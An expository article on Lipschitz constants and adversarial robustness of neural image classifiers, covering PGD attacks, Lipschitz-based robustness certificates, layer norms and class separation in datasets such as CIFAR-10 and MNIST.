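# Lipschitz continuity, local smoothness and the gap between theoretical and achieved robustness of neural networks

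## Adversarial perturbations and Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. It matters for neural networks that classify images because someone with access to such a network can alter a photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice and still change the class that the network assigns to it. More than a decade of work has not removed this weakness. A slight alteration is less able to change the class if the network's output changes only slowly around the photograph. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how fast the outputs of trained networks change, to make them change more slowly, and to work out how slowly they could change before accuracy suffers.

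*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality that defines the Lipschitz constant to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

### Scores, norms and the perturbation radius

In an image classifier, a network usually computes a score function F, which maps an image x to one real number per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Only the score function can be Lipschitz, because the classifier's output jumps from "cat" to "dog" at the boundary between them, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. As Brau and colleagues point out, "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with a Lipschitz score function.

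Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. A change to the photograph is a list δ of 3,072 numbers, and a norm measures how large the change is. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

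The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A robustness claim is hard to interpret unless it gives both the radius and the norm. On CIFAR-10, the usual choice is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The other common setting, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, permits different changes. An attacker could shift only one colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, but could not move all 3,072 values by 8/255, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

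### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues had independently shown that small malicious changes could make support vector machines and neural networks misclassify inputs. For an image x and a wrong class l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the classifier output l while keeping all pixel values valid. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was visually hard to tell from the original.

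Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified. Adversarial examples also carried over from one network to another, so they cannot be just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in two, trained a network on each half, and built adversarial examples against the first network. When they enlarged those changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

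The standard attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights; PGD holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use during training on CIFAR-10, it runs as follows:

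1. Start from a random change δ with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x + δ. Its entries give the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss.
3. Keep only the signs of those entries, and move every colour value by α = 2/255 in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back: reset to the limit any entry of δ that has gone beyond ±8/255. (Implementations normally also keep the pixel values between 0 and 1.)
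5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)) ),

where y is the correct label, L here stands for the loss, and proj is the resetting in step 4. The sign appears because of the ℓ∞ norm: when each value has its own separate allowance, the change that raises a locally linear loss the most spends the full allowance on every value. A single step of size ε from the original image is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

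The loss has many local peaks inside the permitted box, and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that used only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient methods do not find them.

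### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and steady errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it gives the correct label at every point within the perturbation radius ε. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) also call this astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The two measures are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

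Robust accuracy requires an answer to be both correct on the original image and stable around it, and either property can hold without the other. Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust at x if it gives the same answer throughout the ball around x, and astute at x if that answer is also correct. A program that answers "horse" to every image is stable everywhere, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because one test image in ten shows a horse. Real networks can also be confidently wrong on single images, and a proof of stability then guarantees only that the network remains wrong throughout the ball.

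Nobody can test every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball, so published robust accuracies nearly always come from attacks. These figures are upper estimates, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The size of the error depends on the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack tends to give figures about one percentage point above AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one defence at 18.50% under AutoAttack and at 7.40% after evaluators attacked it with more restarts. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which someone has proved correct classification throughout the ball, is a lower bound on robust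 accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The leading entry as of April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below that particular baseline, but the loss is usually larger. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture and found a mean loss of 7.92 percentage points of clean accuracy.

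Robust accuracy also depends on the assumption that an image's correct label stays correct throughout the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this in a study with human viewers and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. The study was small, and it used attacks on an unusually robust network, which tend to produce changes that also fool people. But if the estimate holds, 100% is not a sensible target for a test of this kind.

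### Global and local Lipschitz constants

A score function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. This is the global constant, because the pairs may lie anywhere. For a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the link to the gradient: L equals the supremum of the gradient's norm, in effect its largest value. Going from x to x′ in a straight line, the function accumulates its slope along the way, so it cannot change by more than the steepest slope times the distance. Close to the steepest point, two neighbouring inputs come as near to that ratio as one likes.

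Most networks are not differentiable everywhere, because their usual activation function, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which has no derivative at zero. But a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over the regions, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this result that covers both points without a derivative and networks with several outputs.

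The gradient has to be measured in the dual of the norm used for the input. When ℓ∞ measures the input change, the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This explains much of the difference between an attack and random noise. Suppose a linear score on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 partial derivatives, each of size 0.01. No single colour value has much effect, but the ℓ1 norm is 30.7, so moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.96. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.02.

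A local Lipschitz constant is the Lipschitz constant of a function restricted to a ball of stated radius around one input. For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute the function of one variable that is 0 for negative x, 10x between 0 and 0.1, and 1 for larger x. Its global constant is 10. Within a radius of 0.3 around the input 0.5, the function is flat and the local constant is 0. Within a radius of 0.45, the ball extends down to 0.05 and includes part of the slope, so the local constant is 10. A local constant is therefore incomplete without its radius, as is a robustness claim.

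Definitions of the local Lipschitz constant differ in which points they compare, and this affects its value. Jordan and Dimakis compare all pairs of points in the region, while Yang and colleagues compare only the centre with the other points in the ball, one score at a time. In the example with radius 0.45, the steepest change measured from the centre is from 1 at x = 0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0.05, a ratio of about 1.1, while the all-pairs constant is 10. The centre version is enough for robustness because every attack starts from the original image. The all-pairs version is never smaller, so it is a safe substitute, though sometimes a very pessimistic one. It is also the version that equals the largest gradient norm.

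### Two senses of local smoothness

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". In work on robustness it has at least two meanings. Yang and colleagues mean a small local Lipschitz constant, so that the scores change little around the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, are concerned with low curvature, which means that the gradient of the loss changes little and the network behaves almost linearly near an input. The second sense is close to the one in optimization theory, where the gradient of a β-smooth function changes at a rate of at most β.

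A function can have a small Lipschitz constant without low curvature, and vice versa. The line 1000x has no curvature but a Lipschitz constant of 1000. The function 0.001 · sin(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but high curvature, since its slope swings between 1 and −1 over a distance of about 0.003. If the gradient at x has ℓ2 norm g and changes at a rate of at most β, then the local Lipschitz constant within radius r is at most g + βr, so low curvature helps a network whose gradient at the data is already small. From here on, "local smoothness" means a small local Lipschitz constant unless stated otherwise.

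### The first bounds, and a puzzle

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suspected that large Lipschitz constants helped explain adversarial examples. If layer k of a network can enlarge a change by a factor of at most L_k, the whole network can enlarge it by at most the product of these factors. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU, L_k can be the matrix's largest singular value (the most by which it stretches any vector), because the ReLU never enlarges a difference. Szegedy and colleagues computed these bounds for AlexNet, then a leading image classifier. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product, ignoring the normalization layers, is about 793,000. They considered the bounds consistent with the adversarial examples they had found, and proposed penalizing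 each layer's bound during training.

They also noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist. The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, since it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the example of a two-layer ReLU network for |x|, which has a true constant of 1 but a bound of 2. Such bounds can grow exponentially with depth, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that the gradients near a given input may be far smaller. AlexNet's bound of 793,000 is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour around any one photograph, which is why later work turned to local constants.

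Yang and colleagues proved that when the classes in a dataset are far enough apart, there is a locally smooth score function whose classifier is correct on every input and at every point within the perturbation radius. They found that standard image datasets have this separation, except for a few faulty images. Yet the best network on RobustBench still fails on more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images.

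## How a Lipschitz bound guarantees a robust prediction

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat with a margin of m, and a perturbation can change each of its scores by at most L times the perturbation's size. An attacker has to bring the margin down to zero to change the prediction. The attacker can lower the cat score and raise another class's score at the same time, so the margin can fall by at most 2L per unit of perturbation. Therefore, no perturbation smaller than m/(2L) can change the prediction.

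### Deriving the certificate

Let c be the class that the network predicts for an image x, and suppose that every score F_j satisfies

|F_j(x + δ) − F_j(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for all perturbations δ no larger than some radius R. For such a δ, the score of class c is still at least F_c(x) − L‖δ‖, and the score of any other class j is at most F_j(x) + L‖δ‖. Subtracting gives

F_c(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ m − 2L‖δ‖,

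which is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/2L. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation smaller than min(R, m/2L). Researchers call such a radius a certificate. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, prove a certificate of this form.

In an invented example, a network gives scores of 5.2 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.0 for frog, so the margin is 2, and L is 4 within a radius of R = 0.5. The certified radius is the smaller of 0.5 and 2/8, which is 0.25. At a distance of 0.2, the cat score is at least 4.4 and the dog score is at most 4.0, so the prediction is still cat. At 0.25, both scores could be 4.2, so the bound no longer guarantees the prediction.

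One can also fix a perturbation radius ε, no larger than R, and certify every correctly classified image whose margin exceeds 2Lε. The share of test images certified this way is the certified accuracy at ε.

L has to be an upper bound on the true constant, since dividing by too small a number gives too large a radius. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of computing a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Programming errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo, a method of training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that radius.

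### The ℓ2 form

If L bounds the change in the whole list of scores, measured in the ℓ2 norm, the certificate improves to m/(√2·L). Lowering the cat score by a and raising the dog score by a reduces the margin by 2a but changes the list by only √2·a. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 for each unit of change in the list. With L = 4 in this sense, the invented example has a certificate of 2/(√2·4), or about 0.35, instead of 0.25.

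The gain depends on the stronger assumption that L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the list of scores as a whole. If we know only that each of ten scores has a constant of at most L, the whole list could have a constant as large as √10·L, and using that number in the ℓ2 formula would give a worse certificate than m/2L. Brau and colleagues state the general rule that when the same ℓp norm measures the inputs and the scores, the certificate is m/(2^(1/q)·L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor in front of L is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

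### Why the radius R has to appear

A local bound gives no information about the function outside the ball in which it holds. For example, suppose the score of class A is the ramp function from the previous section, which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.1 and is flat elsewhere, and the score of class B is always 0.5. At x = 0.5, class A leads by 0.5. Both scores are flat within a radius of 0.3, so L is 0 there and the certified radius m/2L is infinite. But class A's lead disappears at x = 0.05, which is 0.45 away. Capping the certified radius at R = 0.3 makes the certificate correct.

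A larger R raises the cap, but it can also raise L, because the larger ball may contain steeper places. Suppose that the constants around the cat photograph, whose margin is 2, grow as follows:

| R | L within R | m/2L | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The radius R limits the certificate in the smallest ball, while the local Lipschitz bound L limits it in the two largest. The certified radius is greatest near the value of R that equals m/2L, which a binary search can find.

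Muthukumar and Sulam make the same tradeoff in ReLU networks. A neuron whose input is well below zero outputs 0 and still does after a small perturbation, so the calculation of L can leave it out. Leaving out more neurons lowers L, but it also shrinks the ball in which all of them provably stay at 0. In settings they call typical, this made L two to three times smaller than the global Lipschitz constant.

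### Bounding the difference between two scores

A prediction depends only on the differences between scores, so bounding each score separately can waste much of the certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bounded the differences directly, in what they presented as the first formal robustness guarantee for individual inputs. They proved that the prediction at x stays the same for every δ with

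‖δ‖_p ≤ max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of [F_c(x) − F_j(x)] / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇F_c(y) − ∇F_j(y)‖_q over all points y within distance R of x. The q-norm is again the dual of the p-norm. They call the largest of these gradient norms the local cross-Lipschitz constant.

The proof follows the difference F_c − F_j along the straight line from x to x + δ:

1. The difference changes by the integral, along the line, of the inner product of its gradient with δ.
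2. Hölder's inequality bounds this inner product by ‖δ‖_p times the q-norm of the gradient.
3. For class j to catch up, the total change must be at least the lead F_c(x) − F_j(x). So ‖δ‖_p must be at least that lead divided by the average gradient norm along the line.
4. Nobody knows in advance which line an attacker will take, so the proof replaces the average with the maximum over the whole ball of radius R. This step is valid only for perturbations inside the ball, which is why the guarantee cannot exceed R.
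5. The argument holds for every R, so one may choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the scores are continuously differentiable, but those of a ReLU network are not. Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation of the ReLU in their experiments.

Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate is never worse than m/2L when L is the largest gradient norm of any single score in the ball, because the gradient norm of a difference is at most the sum of the two gradient norms. It can be much better when the scores rise and fall together. Suppose that class A has the score 50x + 1 and class B the score 49x. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the steeper score has a Lipschitz constant of 50, so m/2L is 0.01. The difference between the scores is x + 1, which has a slope of 1, so their certificate is 1, the exact distance to the decision boundary at x = −1. They show that the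 formula is exact for every linear classifier. The formula also compares each rival class's lead with that rival's own gradient, so a steep score has little effect on the certificate if its class is far behind.

They also proposed a training penalty based on this idea, equal to the average squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient differences at the training images. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the penalty nor the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, so training does not penalize slopes that cannot affect a prediction. But the penalty covers only the training images, whereas the theorem needs the maximum over a ball, so training with the penalty does not by itself produce a certificate.

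### Why neither L nor the margin means anything alone

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes none of its predictions. The margin and L both grow tenfold, so the certificate also stays the same. We therefore can't tell which of two networks is more robust from their Lipschitz constants alone, even if one is 5 and the other is 50. Ordinary training makes this comparison even less reliable, because it can raise L without moving any decision boundary. Once a network classifies an image correctly, scaling up all the scores by a common factor further reduces the cross-entropy loss on that image.

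A Lipschitz constant of zero does not make a classifier accurate. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, with "horse" highest, has L = 0 and an infinite certified radius around every input, including the ones it misclassifies.

A large margin can be just as misleading. Brau and colleagues plotted how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image, along the direction that lowers it fastest and a random perpendicular direction. They compared an ordinarily trained ResNet-56, a standard image classifier with 56 layers, with a network whose layers keep its Lipschitz constant to at most 1. The ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34 under the ℓ2 formula.

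The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is about thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, but its prediction withstands perturbations more than three times as large. The ResNet-56's margin falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit, so its Lipschitz constant must be above 100. The comparison favours the ResNet-56, since 0.07 is the distance to an actual change of class, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network's distance is at least 0.24. However, the comparison covers only one image, and 0.24 is about half the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that robustness tests often use.

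### A sufficient condition but not a necessary one

The certificate covers the worst case, in which the scores change as fast as they can, in the most harmful direction, all the way from x to the edge of the ball. Real score functions need not do this. If class A leads class B by 2 + sin(1000x), the lead changes at a rate of up to 1000, so the certificate at x = 0 is 2/1000 = 0.002. But the lead never drops below 1, so no perturbation changes the prediction. A prediction can therefore be completely robust and still have a small certificate, even when the local constant is computed exactly.

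Global constants are even more misleading, because the steepest point in the input space determines them. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. The transitions determine its global constant, although its robustness depends on the flat regions. In the example with the ramp from 0 to 0.1, the global constant of 10 gives a certificate of 0.5/10 = 0.05 at x = 0.5. Restricting the calculation to the flat region gives 0.4, close to the true distance of 0.45. If the ramp rose ten times as fast, from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, the global certificate would shrink to 0.005, even though the prediction at 0.5 would become slightly more robust because the boundary would be 0.495 away.

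Hein and Andriushchenko measured this effect in networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, under four kinds of regularization. For each test image, they computed one certificate from a global bound and another from a local bound. The local certificate was better in every case. On average, the global certificate was 0.21 to 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.13 to 0.24 times on CIFAR-10, depending on the regularization. These ratios partly reflect how loose each bound was, since neither was an exact Lipschitz constant. They expected global bounds to be too coarse to be useful in deeper networks.

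The gap between the certificate and the true robustness depends on the score function, not on the classifier's decisions. For any classifier with two classes, the distance from x to the decision boundary, taken as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score that makes the certificate exact. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and yields the same predictions as the original score. Brau and colleagues describe networks trained to approximate it, which they call signed distance classifiers. For an ordinary trained network, this score is of little practical help, because computing it requires finding the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is the problem that the certificate avoids.

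### Large layer norms in robust networks

Many attempts to make networks robust have tried to keep the norm of each layer small. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, describe the reasoning behind these attempts. According to this reasoning, large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which leads to a large local constant around the data, and the scores then change sharply enough there to alter predictions.

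A network can have large layer norms and a small global Lipschitz constant. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 1000 and the second by 0, and the next layer might multiply the first by 0 and the second by 1000. Each layer has a norm of 1000 and the product of the norms is a million, but the output is always zero, so the global constant is 0. This network is useless as a classifier, and it shows only that the layer norms alone don't determine the global constant.

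Liang and Huang proved a stronger result about the link between the global and the local constant. If any two inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, there are networks with 100% robust accuracy at ε and arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. Their construction starts from a network that is robust on data with all values between 0 and 1. They then require it to output about −1.1 on a box of inputs with values between 2 and 3, and about 0.1 on another box just beyond it. The outputs on the two boxes differ by at least 1, so the slope between them grows without limit as the gap closes. No data lie in this region, so robust accuracy is unaffected. The proof deliberately places the steep slope far from the data, so it is not evidence that trained networks do the same.

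Liang and Huang trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with methods that shrink layer norms: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; singular value clipping, which limits how much a layer can stretch any vector; and their own norm decay, which penalizes a layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm directly. All of these networks had practically zero robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 and 4/255, so the comparison uses a radius of 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, with the strongest of four settings for each method.

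| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in all sixteen cases. Milder settings had mixed effects, and one form of clipping raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%. Liang and Huang also trained the same architectures on attacked images, using three methods of adversarial training. The resulting networks were far more robust, yet their layer norms were at least as large as those of the ordinary networks. Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the norms may make it harder for a network to become flat around the data while still fitting the labels.

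These results suggest that layer norms are a poor indicator of robustness, but they are weaker evidence about Lipschitz constants. Liang and Huang did not report the local constants or the margins of their networks, and the certificate depends on both. Their penalties also did not cover the batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. In some runs, they found that the norms of these layers grew very large. They think this growth compensated for the smaller norms of the other layers. If so, some of the penalized networks may not have had smaller Lipschitz constants.

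Liang and Huang also attacked a network by Li and colleagues whose layers all have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, which rules out this kind of compensation. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, and its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. However, its Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. To guarantee a prediction at that distance, a network with a constant of 1 needs a margin of √2 × 1.74, or about 2.5, which is roughly seven times the margin of the 1-Lipschitz network in Brau and colleagues' example.

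## Why separated classes allow a robust and accurate classifier

A classifier that labels a cat photograph and a dog photograph correctly has to switch classes somewhere between them. If the photographs are almost identical, the switch has to happen in the narrow space between them, so at least one gets a small certificate. The scores can change gradually when the photographs are far apart. Yang and colleagues make this idea precise in a theorem.

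### r-separation and the theorem

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart in the norm used to measure perturbations. The condition applies to the distribution's support, which is the set of all inputs it can produce, and not only to the inputs in a particular dataset.

For r-separated data, they write down a suitable function explicitly. For each class i, let

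f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r,

where dist(x, class i) is the distance from x to the nearest input in the support of class i. The classifier outputs the class with the smallest f_i, which is simply the nearest class. (To keep the convention that the highest score wins, take −f_i as the score of class i.) Their theorem is that each f_i changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance around the data, and that the classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% at radius r. The proof takes three steps:

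1. Take any two points x and x′. One way to get from x to class i is to go to x′ first and then on to the input of class i nearest to x′. So dist(x, class i) is at most ‖x − x′‖ + dist(x′, class i). The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − x′‖, and f_i differs by at most ‖x − x′‖/r.
2. Suppose that x is an input of class y. Then f_y(x) = 0, because x is itself in class y. Every other class is at least 2r away, so f_j(x) ≥ 2 for every other class j. The margin is therefore at least 2.
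3. A perturbation of size r or less changes each f_i by at most 1. For the perturbed input x′, this gives f_j(x′) ≥ f_j(x) − 1 ≥ f_y(x) + 1 ≥ f_y(x′), so class y is still the nearest.

The third step uses the certificate m/2L from the previous section, which Yang and colleagues prove as a separate lemma. With m = 2 and L = 1/r, the certificate equals r. Dividing the distances by r only rescales the scores and does not affect the certificate.

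### A worked example, and the tie at distance r

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, class A occupies the interval from 0 to 0.2, and class B the interval from 0.6 to 1.0. The gap is 0.4, so r is 0.2 and the Lipschitz constant 1/r is 5.

| x | f_A(x) | f_B(x) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B |
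| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | B |

An attacker who starts at 0.2 and may move by 0.19 reaches 0.39, where the prediction is still A. An attacker who may move by exactly 0.2 reaches 0.4, where the two functions are equal. The inequalities in the third step of the proof allow this tie, because they show only that f_j is at least as large as f_y.

No tie-breaking rule or other classifier can fix this. The point 0.4 is exactly 0.2 away from both 0.2, which belongs to A, and 0.6, which belongs to B, so any label for it is wrong for one of them. The guarantee therefore requires either that the perturbation be strictly smaller than r or that the classes be strictly more than 2r apart. This makes no practical difference on the image datasets below, because their classes are all further apart than the guarantee requires.

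The theorem describes f as locally Lipschitz, in a ball of radius r around each input, but the first step of the proof works for any two points, however far they are from the data. So f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r on the whole input space. UCSD ML's blog post on the result, *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, describes enforcing a global bound as too strict. That may be true of the available methods for training networks, but it doesn't follow from the data. An ideal classifier may have sharp transitions between the classes, as Hein and Andriushchenko expected, but it doesn't need them when the classes are separated.

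With two classes, a single function is enough. Calling them + and −, Yang and colleagues use

f(x) = [dist(x, class −) − dist(x, class +)] / 2r

and predict + where f is positive. Each of the two distances changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so their difference changes by at most two, and f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. On the data, f is at least 1 in class + and at most −1 in class −, so a perturbation smaller than r cannot bring it to zero. In the example, with A as class +, f is 1 at 0.2 and falls in a straight line to −1 at 0.6.

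### Separation is also necessary

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, discuss the converse, that a classifier can have 100% robust accuracy at radius r only if the classes are at least 2r apart, leaving aside inputs that have zero probability. If two inputs of different classes were closer than that, the point halfway between them would be less than r from each, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. Chowdhury and Urner count only perturbations strictly smaller than r, so classes exactly 2r apart cause no conflict.

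When the classes are too close, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can be very different. Chowdhury and Urner consider a distribution with only two inputs, which are equally likely, belong to different classes and are less than r apart. The classifier that labels both correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of 0%, because an attacker can turn either input into the other. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere has clean and robust accuracies of 50%, and no classifier has a higher robust accuracy. Better training could not remove this tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

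However, accuracy and robustness conflict only slightly when few inputs violate the separation. Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate of a distribution as the probability that an input lies within r of the decision boundary of a reference classifier. If the margin rate at r is 1%, the most accurate classifier is within one percentage point of the best possible robust accuracy, and the most robust classifier is within one point of the best possible clean accuracy.

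Chowdhury and Urner's reference classifier assigns each point to the nearest class, as Yang and colleagues' does. They use it to argue against one perturbation radius for all inputs. In their example, two inputs on the left of a plane, at (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), belong to different classes and are 0.2 apart. Two inputs on the right, at (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), belong to different classes and are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is perfectly robust at radius 0.1, the largest radius the left pair allows, but it passes needlessly close to the lower input on the right. Chowdhury and Urner would prefer a boundary that stays further from the inputs where the classes are further apart.

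The function f already has this property. At an input x of class y, its certificate m/2L equals half the distance from x to the nearest other class, whatever the value of r in the formula. This is 0.1 for each input on the left and 0.55 for each on the right. The radius r in the theorem is the smallest of these certificates, so a single pair of unusually similar images can determine it for a whole dataset.

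### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Nobody knows the full distribution of photographs, so Yang and colleagues measured the distances in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from ImageNet in nine broad classes). For each training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label, in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem requires the smallest of these distances to exceed 2ε, where ε is the usual perturbation radius for the dataset.

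| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance | Train–train distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets meet the condition, though SVHN does so by a much smaller margin than the others. Yang and colleagues summarize the separation as three to seven times the typical radius ε, but the theorem requires a comparison with 2ε, which the last column gives.

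On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images from different classes is 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness levels. Even the most similar pair therefore differs by that much in at least one colour value, while an attacker may change each value by only 8 levels. These two searches did not compare test images with each other, but Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) computed the minimum over the training and test sets together in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* and also found 0.212. A classifier could therefore be perfectly accurate on these 60,000 images and robust up to a radius of about 0.106, half this distance and more than three times the usual attack radius of 8 levels.

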